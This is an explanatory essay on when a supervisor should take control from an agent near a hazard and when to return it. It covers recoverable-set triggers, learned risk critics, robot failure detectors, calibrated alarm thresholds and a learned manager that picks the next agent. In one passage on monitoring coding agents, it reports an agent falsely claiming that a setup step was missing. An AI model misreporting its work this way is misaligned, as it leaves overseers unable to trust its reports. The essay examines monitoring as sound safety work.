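# When to Return Control to an Agent After a Safety Violation

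## The decisions a supervisor makes when an agent nears a hazard

In supervised control, an agent does a task and a supervisor decides whether it may continue. The agent might be a human driver, a pilot, a robot arm or an AI program that edits code. The supervisor, which can be a person or a system, decides who has control and need not be able to do the task itself. When the agent comes too close to a hazard, the supervisor can give control to a fallback, the person or controller that acts in the agent's place. The supervisor may later return control to the agent, a step called handback. Control engineers, roboticists, vehicle regulators and researchers in reinforcement learning (training agents through reward) have all proposed rules for these changes of control, under various names.

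An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes a car for long stretches without further commands from the driver. The system is in primary control of the car during those stretches, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026). Suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a motorway, a lorry stands still in its lane, and the system does not slow down. A draft standard for such systems from ARAI, India's automotive research association, defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avert. At 20 m/s, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the risk becomes imminent when the gap falls to 40 metres. An emergency function brakes, the driver takes the wheel and steers round the lorry, and a minute later the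 road ahead is empty. Someone must now decide when to let the system drive again.

### Four decisions

The supervisor has to decide when to intervene. The condition for intervening is called the trigger, and here it could be the 40-metre gap or something more cautious.

The supervisor also has to decide who acts next. The driver is the obvious choice, though a routine that can only brake would do for a few seconds. The supervisor doesn't have to replace the agent, either. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained a manager, a supervisor that only chooses which team member acts next. It chooses again whenever the team breaks one of its limits, and it may reappoint the agent that broke the limit if no alternative is better.

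The condition for returning control to an agent need not be the reverse of the condition for taking it away. Some automatic safety systems release control as soon as the trigger stops, while others wait for a further condition. The scheme of Fuchs and colleagues has no rule for returning control. Whichever agent the manager appoints stays in charge until the next violation, so an agent that loses control to one that never commits a violation never gets it back.

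The last decision is whether to respond differently when a hazard recurs. Suppose the automation resumes driving and ten minutes later closes on another stopped vehicle. A supervisor without memory would respond exactly as it did the first time. Whether it should is partly an empirical question, and Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied it in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* using records of AI agents. They fitted two kinds of statistical model to the same data. One kind included the history of earlier incidents, with each incident shifting the forecast for a while before its influence faded, and the other left that history out. On 78 coding-agent sessions held out from the fitting, the history model predicted the timing of incidents better by about 10 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On a second dataset of 9,017 decisions by agents working under conflicting goals,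 the gain was 4.2 units per thousand decisions.

This evidence is modest. The 78 sessions contained only 52 incidents, the labels were provisional, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Better prediction also doesn't establish the cause. An agent's earlier mistake may stay in its working context and cause an error in the next step, or some sessions may be harder and produce more mistakes throughout. Either way, a second violation should count for more than the first, but clearing the context could help only if the earlier mistake is affecting later steps.

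### Violation and failure

A safety violation occurs when an agent crosses a limit the supervisor has set, while a failure is the harm that the limit exists to prevent. In the driving simulation of Fuchs and colleagues, the manager monitors speed and distance to other vehicles, using limits similar to those of the simulated drivers, including a minimum safe distance of 10 metres. A car that comes within 8 metres of another and then pulls away has committed a violation without any failure. The manager's penalties are smaller for violations (5 for speeding and 20 for proximity) than for a collision (75), and only a collision ends the run.

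*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the finer vocabulary that engineers of dependable computers use. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error. Many errors never lead to failures. In the motorway case, the fault might be a camera that misses stationary lorries, the error a picture of the road with no lorry in it, and the failure a crash. Whether a failure has occurred depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The camera, judged alone, has already failed when it misses the lorry, even if the car as a whole has not.

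How much warning a violation gives before a failure depends on where the supervisor sets the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. If the rule is "do not hit the wall", the car has not yet broken it. But stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of more than 1,600 m/s², far more than any brakes can provide, so the crash is already unavoidable.

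A recoverable state is one from which the fallback can still avoid every failure. A limit gives useful warning only if the agent crosses it while the state is still recoverable. Whether a given state is recoverable depends on the fallback. A braking routine that reacts instantly can save the car on the motorway when it is 40 metres from the hazard. A driver who needs two seconds to react travels another 40 metres before braking, and so needs 80.

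### A recovered situation and a recovered agent

After the driver has steered round the lorry, the situation has recovered and every quantity that triggered the takeover is back within its limit, but the agent may still have the fault that stopped it from braking. If low sun blinded the camera, the sun may still be low. If the software cannot recognise stationary lorries, it will still be unable to a minute later. The agent has recovered only when the fault that brought it to the hazard is gone. An empty road is no evidence of this, because it has no obstacle for the agent to miss. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it causes no error, and they distinguish service restoration, the return to correct service, from fault removal.

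An aircraft can be clear of danger while its pilot is still unfit to fly it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's conceptual requirements call for it to end the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, a test that does not include whether the pilot is awake.

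The case for testing only the situation before returning control, and not whether the agent has recovered, depends on how reliable the fallback is and how often the agent will need it. If the monitor always notices the danger and the fallback always works, returning control to an agent that has not recovered leads to another rescue rather than a crash. The case weakens quickly when rescues can fail. If each one succeeds 99 times in 100, the chance that at least one of ten rescues fails is nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

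Not every violation indicates a fault in the agent. If another driver cut in, for example, the automation has nothing to recover from, and withholding control from it has drawbacks but no benefit. A supervisor may also knowingly return control to a faulty agent because the alternatives are worse.

Yan and colleagues include both kinds of recovery in a simulated project that a human and an AI take turns running. One variable measures the project's quality, and another measures an error in the AI's recommendations, which tends to fade with time, whoever is in control. The supervisor can observe the quality and the record of incidents but not this error, so in their model a recent cluster of incidents can justify continued checking even after quality has recovered.

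It is also hard to tell whether an agent has recovered because its own behaviour provides no new evidence while the fallback is acting. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a framework for training robots with automated assistance, includes a probe to preserve direct evidence of how competent the robot's learned policy currently is. The supervisor has to let the agent act to learn whether it should be acting, which can be risky near a hazard.

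### States, policies and values

Much of the research on these decisions uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which choices have uncertain and delayed results. Its states are the situations that can arise, and its actions are the choices open in each. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. The discount, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows the policy:

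V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here a is the action the policy picks in state s, R is the expected immediate reward, T is the transition probability, and the sum is over possible next states s′.

In a simple example, a car near an obstacle can keep its speed or brake. If it keeps its speed, it reaches its destination with probability 0.9, for a reward of 1, or crashes with probability 0.1, for a reward of −5. The task ends either way, so keeping speed is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If the car brakes, it receives no reward now but moves to a clear road and reaches its destination on the next step, for a reward of 1. Braking is therefore worth γ × 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, braking is worth 0.9 and is the better policy. With γ = 0.3, it is worth only 0.3, so the car should keep its speed. If the reward for crashing is −10 instead of −5, keeping speed is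 worth −0.1 and braking is better at any discount factor. The best policy therefore depends on the crash penalty and discount factor that the designer chooses.

A supervisor can have its own decision process, in which each action is a choice of who acts next. The supervisor's rewards may differ from the agent's, and a single choice may last for many of the agent's steps.

"Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. If the state records only the car's speed and its distance from obstacles, then a car with a working camera and a car with a faulty one are in the same state whenever the road looks the same. A supervisor that uses this description can represent whether the situation has recovered, but not whether the agent has. The designer has to add information about the agent to the state, such as the result of a test or a record of past violations.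 Yan and colleagues add counters that rise by one at each incident and then decay.

### Three quantities in tension

Any rule for these decisions trades off intervention frequency (how often the supervisor steps in), task performance (how well or how often the task gets done), and safety (how often failures occur and how severe they are).

An agent may finish quickly but crash often if its supervisor never intervenes. Intervening at every doubt prevents some crashes, but it slows the work, and each change of control adds time, effort or risk. Frequent intervention can even reduce safety. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the F-16 system's development, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection.

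The quantities also distort one another in the records. If the driver rescues the car and it reaches its exit, the trip counts as a success even though the automation needed the driver's help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) calls for a record of who acted at each step and why control changed, so that success after a takeover does not count in favour of the agent's earlier actions. Counting handbacks needs similar care. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people working alongside AI agents in a web browser, treats control as handed back if the agent takes at least one action after the human's intervention ends. This measures whether control returned, but not whether it should have.

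### Who supervises, and what they can observe

A learned manager like the one Fuchs and colleagues trained receives its own view of the road, and some estimate of what each driver can perceive, only at the start, at each violation and at the end. It does not observe the drivers' individual actions or what they are trying to maximise. It can learn that one driver tends to cause trouble in certain conditions, but not why.

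A verified safety controller is software simple enough that engineers can prove properties of it. It monitors the machine's physical state and the command the agent is about to issue, but not the agent's inner workings. This helps with certification because the proof still holds after any change to the agent. However, these inputs alone give the controller no direct evidence that the agent has recovered.

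Human operators can use context that sensors don't capture, and they can ask why something happened. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, ranks handing control to a person as the response that preserves the least autonomy but is the most reliable once unsupervised operation is no longer justifiable. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a human "in the loop" provides no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change has happened.

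An organisation supervises its AI software agents through logs, permissions and the people who read the logs. In one session that Yan and colleagues examined, a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. It later reported that a setup step was missing when the source it had inspected contained that step. The failed read is easy to detect automatically, but someone has to compare the report with the source to notice that it is false.

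Organisations can also change the agent before they return control to it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies Sheridan's older account of human supervision to coding agents. In that account, the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns, and an intervention can lead back to teaching, so that the agent resumes with revised instructions. But software agents leave work unfinished when they stop. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task. In both cases, someone has to decide whether to abort an action already under way, let it finish its current step, or undo it.

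## How a supervisor recognises that the agent is too close to a hazard

### Fixed limits

The simplest trigger compares one measurement with a threshold that an engineer chose in advance. The supervisor might intervene whenever the car comes within 10 metres of another vehicle, or whenever it exceeds 30 m/s. A rule like this needs one sensor and almost no computation, and anyone can check from the records whether the supervisor applied it correctly.

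A fixed distance limit can fail because the danger of a given distance depends on speed. In another example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft must stay 30 metres from its leader. Like the car two feet from the wall, it can be obeying the rule but already closing too fast to keep obeying it. A fixed limit can also be too strict. Cars in a traffic jam may spend an hour 3 metres apart at walking pace, and a supervisor with a 10-metre limit would keep the automation from driving for the whole hour.

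### Recoverable states

A better trigger depends on whether the state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) builds on Simplex, a design in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex, unverified one. From any state in the paper's recoverable set, the verified controller can keep the system in that set. It takes control from the agent when the forward switching condition holds, meaning that one more step by the agent could take the system out of the set.

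Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Once the brakes are on, the car needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so any gap of at least 10 metres is recoverable. But the supervisor checks only every half second. If it finds a gap of 11 metres and leaves the agent in control, the car covers 5 metres before the next check, and the remaining 6 metres are too few. The supervisor therefore has to intervene when the gap reaches 10 + 5 = 15 metres. At a speed of v metres per second, the rule is:

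trigger gap = v²/10 + 0.5v

| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Distance between checks (m) | Trigger gap (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 90 | 15 | 105 |

A fixed limit of 15 metres would be right only at 10 m/s. At 5 m/s, it is three times the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle still hits it at nearly 16 m/s.

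Mehmood and colleagues generalise the test using a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the car, h is the gap minus v²/10. The supervisor multiplies the fastest rate at which h could fall by the time between checks, and intervenes if h is smaller than the result. At a steady 10 m/s, h falls by 5 in half a second, so the supervisor again intervenes when the gap is less than 15 metres.

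The fastest rate has to allow for the worst action the agent could take, but the 15-metre figure holds only if the agent does not speed up. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², then in half a second it covers 5.4 metres and reaches 11.5 m/s. It then needs another 13.2 metres to stop, which increases the trigger gap to 18.6 metres.

Few machines have a recoverable set that can be written as a short formula. For the others, Hobbs and colleagues describe a supervisor that simulates the fallback's manoeuvre from the present state at every check. The F-16's ground collision system works this way, intervening when the projected pull-up would enter a safety buffer above the mapped terrain. The simulation usually needs little enough computation to run on board, but its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

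Either version depends on accurate inputs. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s², the trigger gap at 10 m/s should be nearly 22 metres, and a supervisor that still uses the dry-road braking figure will intervene too late. The supervisor also needs the obstacle's position. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that locating obstacles is the weak point for self-driving cars, because interpreting the sensors is harder and more error-prone than controlling the vehicle.

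Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions), but they doubt that a conventional monitor can be all three. Their example is a car driving through falling snow with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the monitor treats snowflakes as obstacles, the car brakes on an empty road. If it ignores close reflections until they make up 10% of the view, it misses a motorcycle that fills less than that. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would probably be too complex to verify. The researchers instead propose that the main controller select sensor readings as evidence that the path is clear, and that a much smaller monitor check this evidence.

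### Learned estimates of risk

Where nobody can work out the recoverable set, a supervisor can learn from experience which situations tend to end badly. *Recovery RL* (2020), a reinforcement learning method with a learned fallback, uses a safety critic for this. The critic takes in a state and an action, and it estimates the discounted probability that the agent will go on to break a constraint. Breaking the constraint ends the episode, so it corresponds to a failure rather than to an early warning. The critic satisfies a recursive equation:

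Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here cₜ is 1 if the agent has failed at step t and 0 otherwise. After a failure, Q is 1 because the rest of the right-hand side is zero. Otherwise, the current risk is the average risk at the next step multiplied by the discount γ, assuming the agent keeps following its own policy. Training moves the estimate for each recorded step closer to the right-hand side, so a failure also raises the estimated risk of the earlier situations that led to it.

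The supervisor intervenes when Q exceeds a threshold, and the discount factor γ determines how early this happens. A failure that is certain to occur in k steps has a Q of γᵏ. With a threshold of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the supervisor intervenes up to 15 steps ahead. With γ = 0.5, it intervenes only up to 2 steps ahead. The discount also makes Q hard to read as a probability. With γ = 0.9, a Q of 0.206 could mean certain failure in 15 steps or a 23% chance of failure at the next step, and these call for different responses.

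The critic's estimate also assumes that the agent stays in control, so it doesn't measure recoverability, which depends on what the fallback can do. A reckless agent 200 metres from a stopped lorry may have a high Q even though the fallback has plenty of room, and the supervisor will then intervene long before it needs to. An agent that is good at swerving may have a low Q where a fallback that can only brake could no longer stop in time. If that agent then fails to swerve, the supervisor can't prevent the collision.

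The critic also has to learn from examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on a real road. Its estimates are least reliable in situations its data did not cover, and the agent is often least reliable in those situations too.

### Signs that the agent is outside its experience

Some supervisors treat unfamiliarity as the warning sign. They need only examples of the agent succeeding, and they intervene when the current run stops resembling those examples. Most recent work concerns robots that learn from human demonstrations, where "failure" usually means that the robot did not complete its task, whether or not it caused harm.

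*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which scores how unusual the robot's camera images and joint positions are. The best-performing score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. The network turns unfamiliar observations into improbably large noise, and the supervisor intervenes when the size exceeds a threshold that varies during the task.

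They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. Random guessing would average 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean, for example, 5% false alarms and 57% of failures caught. These averages are slightly optimistic because they use the best of several scores in each setting, chosen after the results were known.

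A supervisor can also look for signs of trouble in the agent's plans. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel for robots that plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that successive plans overlap. A robot may sensibly plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if its plans keep switching between the two, something is wrong. Sentinel measures how far the overlapping parts of successive plans differ, adds up the differences over the run, and raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

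This can't catch a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. So Sentinel also gives the video so far to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, and asks whether the task is progressing. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent an imminent collision. Agia and colleagues report that the two parts together caught over 97% of failures.

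The plan-comparison part performed much worse when Xu and colleagues tested it alone. It took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 for their own score, and it usually raised the alarm after a successful run would already have finished. They left out the video model and used different tasks, so their result doesn't contradict the 97% figure, but it suggests that the figure may not carry over to other robots.

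*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results. They trained a model of how the camera view normally changes after a given series of commands. Their monitor raises an alarm when the actual view fits this model badly. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 306 of 320 failed runs (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones (2.5%). A version of Xu and colleagues' score caught 61.9% of failures at the same false alarm rate. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, Huang, Cai and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the failures.

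The experimenters deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by making the gripper open. The wrist camera detected 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally, and this rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to stop a robot that has dropped a needle, but a car at 10 m/s would travel almost 10 metres in that time.

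### Setting the threshold from successful runs

All of these detectors need a threshold, and most of the recent ones set it by conformal prediction, which uses past scores to choose a threshold with a known false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the highest of those 19 scores as the threshold. If a new successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and raising a false alarm.

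The argument doesn't cover how many failures the detector will miss. With so few runs, a single outlier can also raise the threshold enough that some methods miss many failures, according to *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which used 20 calibration runs. The evidence is mixed on whether the threshold should change during a run. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a time-varying threshold was more stable across two robot policies than a constant one. Huang and colleagues' time-varying version removed the false alarms on their test runs, but the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 87.5%.

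The bigger assumption is that new runs resemble the old ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that Sentinel's guarantee requires calibration and test runs to be independent draws from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues broke this assumption by giving a robot a green towel when its training had included only white and grey ones, and by starting another task with the towel crumpled. With thresholds set under the familiar conditions, most detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones.

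However, many of those successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered scenes can prepare a detector for new conditions.

### What early and late triggers cost

If the supervisor waits for a gap of 12 metres instead of 15, the car may be only 7 metres from the obstacle when the brakes come on, and would then hit it at about 5.5 m/s. A trigger at 30 metres prevents the crash just as well as one at 15, but the fallback takes control 1.5 seconds earlier on every approach, including those on which the agent was about to brake anyway.

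Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study that measured how early an automatic recovery could begin in the F-16 before pilots would find it a nuisance. Pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, but they get less protection.

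This choice is harder with a learned detector, because there is less evidence early in a run. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates from a robot model's internal activity how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the schedule of an average successful run. At a 5% false alarm rate in simulation, the monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. Some of the failures had presumably not begun at the early checks, so the low early figures aren't entirely due to slow detection. But to catch more failures by halfway, a supervisor has to lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms, or use a better detector.

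Detection time is a poor measure by itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can achieve a short detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every run.

### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Four fifths of the runs in Huang and colleagues' test were failures. That is a sensible way to test a detector, but it makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in service. In the test, 306 of the 308 alarms were correct. Suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, monitors 100,000 runs of a robot that fails once in a thousand runs. It would catch about 96 of the 100 failures, but it would also raise false alarms in 2.5% of the 99,900 successful runs, or about 2,500. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

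In general, if a fraction p of runs fail and the detector has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, then:

P(failure given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

At these rates, the share of alarms that are correct falls as the agent improves, and false alarms outnumber correct ones once fewer than about 1 run in 39 fails.

At one failure in a thousand, the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily about 26 times for each correct alarm. If each correct alarm prevents a failure, this is worthwhile when a failure does more harm than 26 unnecessary interventions. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16, whose designers tolerate very few false alarms, with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way, since the worst result of a false alarm is that people take the stairs.

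The false alarm rate can be lowered, but proving that it is low takes a lot of data. If one run in a thousand fails, the rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Conformal calibration on N successful runs can't guarantee a rate below 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing 0.1% would take about a thousand successful runs, compared with 19 for a 5% rate.

These are rates per run. A rate per check can look low even when false alarms are frequent. A supervisor that checks every half second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so if 0.1% of them are false alarms, it interrupts the agent needlessly about seven times an hour.

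### Hazards the designer did not foresee

The triggers at the start of this section, such as a distance limit or a recoverable set, protect only against the hazards that the designer described, and more accurate calculation doesn't change this. If the designer thought of collisions with vehicles but not of a load falling off a lorry, every measurement may stay within its limit until the car hits the load. Listing more hazards helps, but the list is unlikely to be complete. Xu and colleagues illustrate six ways in which one robot failed at the single task of putting a square on a peg.

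The usual alternative to writing the limit down is to learn it from data. Detectors trained this way do catch some failures that nobody listed, but I find the approach only partly convincing because they detect novelty, which is not the same as danger.

A supervisor that looks only for novelty can flag a harmless green towel and miss a stationary lorry on a motorway, which is a familiar sight but can still kill. Agia and colleagues similarly note that differences from the training data, which some detectors rely on alone, do not always lead to failure.

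So a learned detector makes more sense as an addition to a limit on a known hazard than as a replacement for it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple fault such as a frozen camera. But each addition brings its own false alarms. When they raised an alarm if either their wrist-camera monitor or the novelty score raised one, they caught 5 more of the 320 failures and had one more false alarm among the 80 successful runs. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if these rates held for a robot that fails once in a thousand runs, the second detector would catch one or two more failures in every 100,000 runs and raise about 1,250 more false alarms.

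## A manager that picks the next agent after each violation

When a trigger fires, a supervisor with more than one fallback agent has to choose which acts next. A team can contain several agents, each better than the others in some conditions. Fuchs and colleagues trained a manager to make this choice at each violation and to learn from the outcomes which choices tend to end well. They call the model an Intervening Markov decision process.

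### When the manager chooses

The model adds a cue function, β, to an ordinary Markov decision process. β is 1 in a state that breaks one of the manager's limits and 0 otherwise. In the driving version, β is 1 when the car is going too fast for its stretch of road, is too close to a vehicle whose path it shares or crosses, or has collided. It is also 1 at the end of a run, so that the manager learns how the run turned out.

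The manager never observes the states in which β is 0. Suppose it appoints the human driver when another car is 9 metres away. The driver slows down, waits, turns left and then goes too fast on the far side of the junction. The manager observes the 9-metre gap and the speeding but none of the driving in between. It therefore has far fewer situations to learn about, but it can't distinguish a driver who keeps just outside the limit for a minute from one who never comes near another car.

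Without a further rule, β would trap the manager. When it appoints the driver, the other car is still 9 metres away, so β is still 1 and the manager has to choose again before the driver has done anything. Fuchs and colleagues therefore add a flag, d, which is 1 if the manager has already made an appointment in this state at this time step:

β(s, d) = 1 if s breaks a limit and d = 0, or if s ends the run; otherwise β(s, d) = 0

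The flag lasts for a single time step, and the simulated drivers act every 0.1 seconds. If the car needs two seconds to widen the gap to 10 metres, on a literal reading the manager has to choose an agent again at each of about 20 steps, and each choice counts as an intervention. The intervention count would then depend on how long violations last as well as how many occur.

### The reward, and a problem with its scale

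At the end of each run, the manager receives a reward of 1 if the team reached its goal, minus a penalty for the violations along the way:

reward = 1{goal reached} − tanh(δ Σ ρₓ cₓ)

Here x is a type of violation, cₓ is its cost, ρₓ is its frequency during the run, and δ is a scaling factor. The tanh function rises almost linearly from 0 and then levels off at 1. It keeps the reward between −1 and 1, which helps stabilise training.

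With the published values, the penalty would be nearly the same for any violation, although it is meant to make the manager prefer a speeding violation to a near miss and one near miss to five. The costs are 5 for speeding, 20 for proximity and 75 for a collision, and the scaling factor is 300. Fuchs and colleagues define the frequency only as a ratio. If it is the number of violations per time step, one speeding violation in a 20-second run of 200 steps gives 300 × 5/200 = 7.5, and tanh(7.5) is 0.9999994. The run would have to last about four and a half minutes for that violation to receive half the maximum penalty, which is a long time for a task that involves crossing one junction. If the frequency is instead each type's share of all violations, the smallest possible non-zero input to tanh is 300 × 5 = 1,500.

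In either case, the penalty is practically 1 after any violation. A run that reaches the goal scores 1 if it has no violations and 0 if it has any, be it one speeding violation or twenty near misses. A run that times out without breaking a limit also scores 0, so the manager is rewarded no more for reaching the goal after one violation than for not reaching it at all.

The experiments may not have worked this way. Dividing by 300 instead of multiplying, and counting violations instead of using a ratio, would give penalties of about 0.02 for one speeding violation, 0.07 for one near miss and 0.24 for a collision. This is the kind of graded scale the researchers describe. Their table of values also labels the three costs with the symbol for frequency, so a misprint is plausible. Anyone who reuses the published values should check this first.

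Training gives the same reward to every choice of agent in a run. If the manager makes one good choice and one bad one and the car crashes, both get a low reward, and telling them apart takes many more runs.

### Where each agent is likely to lead

To choose well, the manager needs to know where each agent will probably take the team before the next intervention. Fuchs and colleagues model this as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between states until it enters an absorbing state, which it can't leave. While an agent is in charge, the absorbing states are the next violation and the end of the run.

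Suppose the team has just broken a limit in state s1. From there, an agent either moves to a safe state s2 or breaks a limit again, and from s2 it may reach the goal. Two agents are available:

| From | To | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | s2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| s1 | new violation | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| s2 | goal | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| s2 | s2 (no change) | 0 | 0.4 |
| s2 | new violation | 0.3 | 0.1 |

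For agent A, the chance of reaching the goal before another violation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Agent B sometimes waits in s2, so its chance of reaching the goal from there is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83. Its chance from s1 is 0.95 × 0.83 = 0.79.

With more states, the same calculation is easier in matrix form. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between states that don't cue the manager, with s1 counted among them once the manager has made its appointment. Let R hold the probabilities of moving from those states to an absorbing one. Then:

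B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

The inverse equals I + Q + Q² + Q³ and so on, which adds up the ways of staying out of the absorbing states for no steps, one step, two steps and more. For agent B, with rows for s1 and s2:

Q = [0, 0.95; 0, 0.4] and R = [0, 0.05; 0.5, 0.1]

(I − Q)⁻¹ = [1, 1.58; 0, 1.67]

B = [0.79, 0.21; 0.83, 0.17]

The first column of the result is the chance of reaching the goal, and the second is the chance of another violation. The inverse also gives the expected number of time steps in each state. Starting from s1, agent B takes 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 steps on average to reach the goal or the next violation, while agent A takes 1.8.

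The formula works only if the agent is certain to reach an absorbing state eventually. If agent B always stayed in s2, the matrix I − Q would have no inverse. In practice, this could be a car that stops at the junction and never moves again. It breaks no limit on speed or distance, so the manager never picks another agent, and the stuck one stays in charge until the run times out. A supervisor that acts only on violations therefore also needs a limit on how long an agent can go without making progress.

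The value equation then combines these probabilities with the rewards:

V(sⱼ) = Σ_d π(d | sⱼ) Σₖ bⱼₖ(d) [R + γ V(sₖ)]

Here π(d | sⱼ) is the probability that the manager appoints agent d in state sⱼ, and bⱼₖ(d) is the entry of B for the probability that agent d next brings the team to state sₖ. For the best manager, the average over agents becomes a maximum. In practice, the manager doesn't know the agents' probabilities and has to estimate the values from experience.

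Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, each new violation carries a penalty of 0.1 and puts the team back in s1, and γ is 0.9. The value of always appointing agent A satisfies V = 0.56 + 0.44 × (−0.1 + 0.9V), so V is 0.85. Always appointing agent B gives 0.95. The gap of about 0.09 is much smaller than the gap of 0.23 in their chances of reaching the goal without another violation, because in this example the team can try again after a violation. If every new violation were a crash that ruled out another attempt, the whole 0.23 would matter.

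The discount here applies once per appointment, so agent B's extra time adds no further discount. An earlier manager, in Fuchs, Passarella and Conti's *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (2023), applied the discount once for each elementary move the appointed agent made.

Fuchs and colleagues prove that a standard learning method converges to the best manager when the number of states is finite. The proof assumes the reward depends on one appointment and its result, but the tanh penalty depends on every violation in the run. The driving experiments also use continuous states and neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof therefore supports the general approach but doesn't guarantee that the trained driving manager was the best possible.

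### When to reappoint the agent that broke the limit

In the example, the manager should appoint agent B in s1 whichever agent caused the violation, because the chance of reaching the goal is 0.79 with agent B and 0.56 with agent A. Agent B therefore keeps control even if it caused the violation. Reappointing the agent that broke the limit is optimal whenever that agent still has the highest expected value from the current state.

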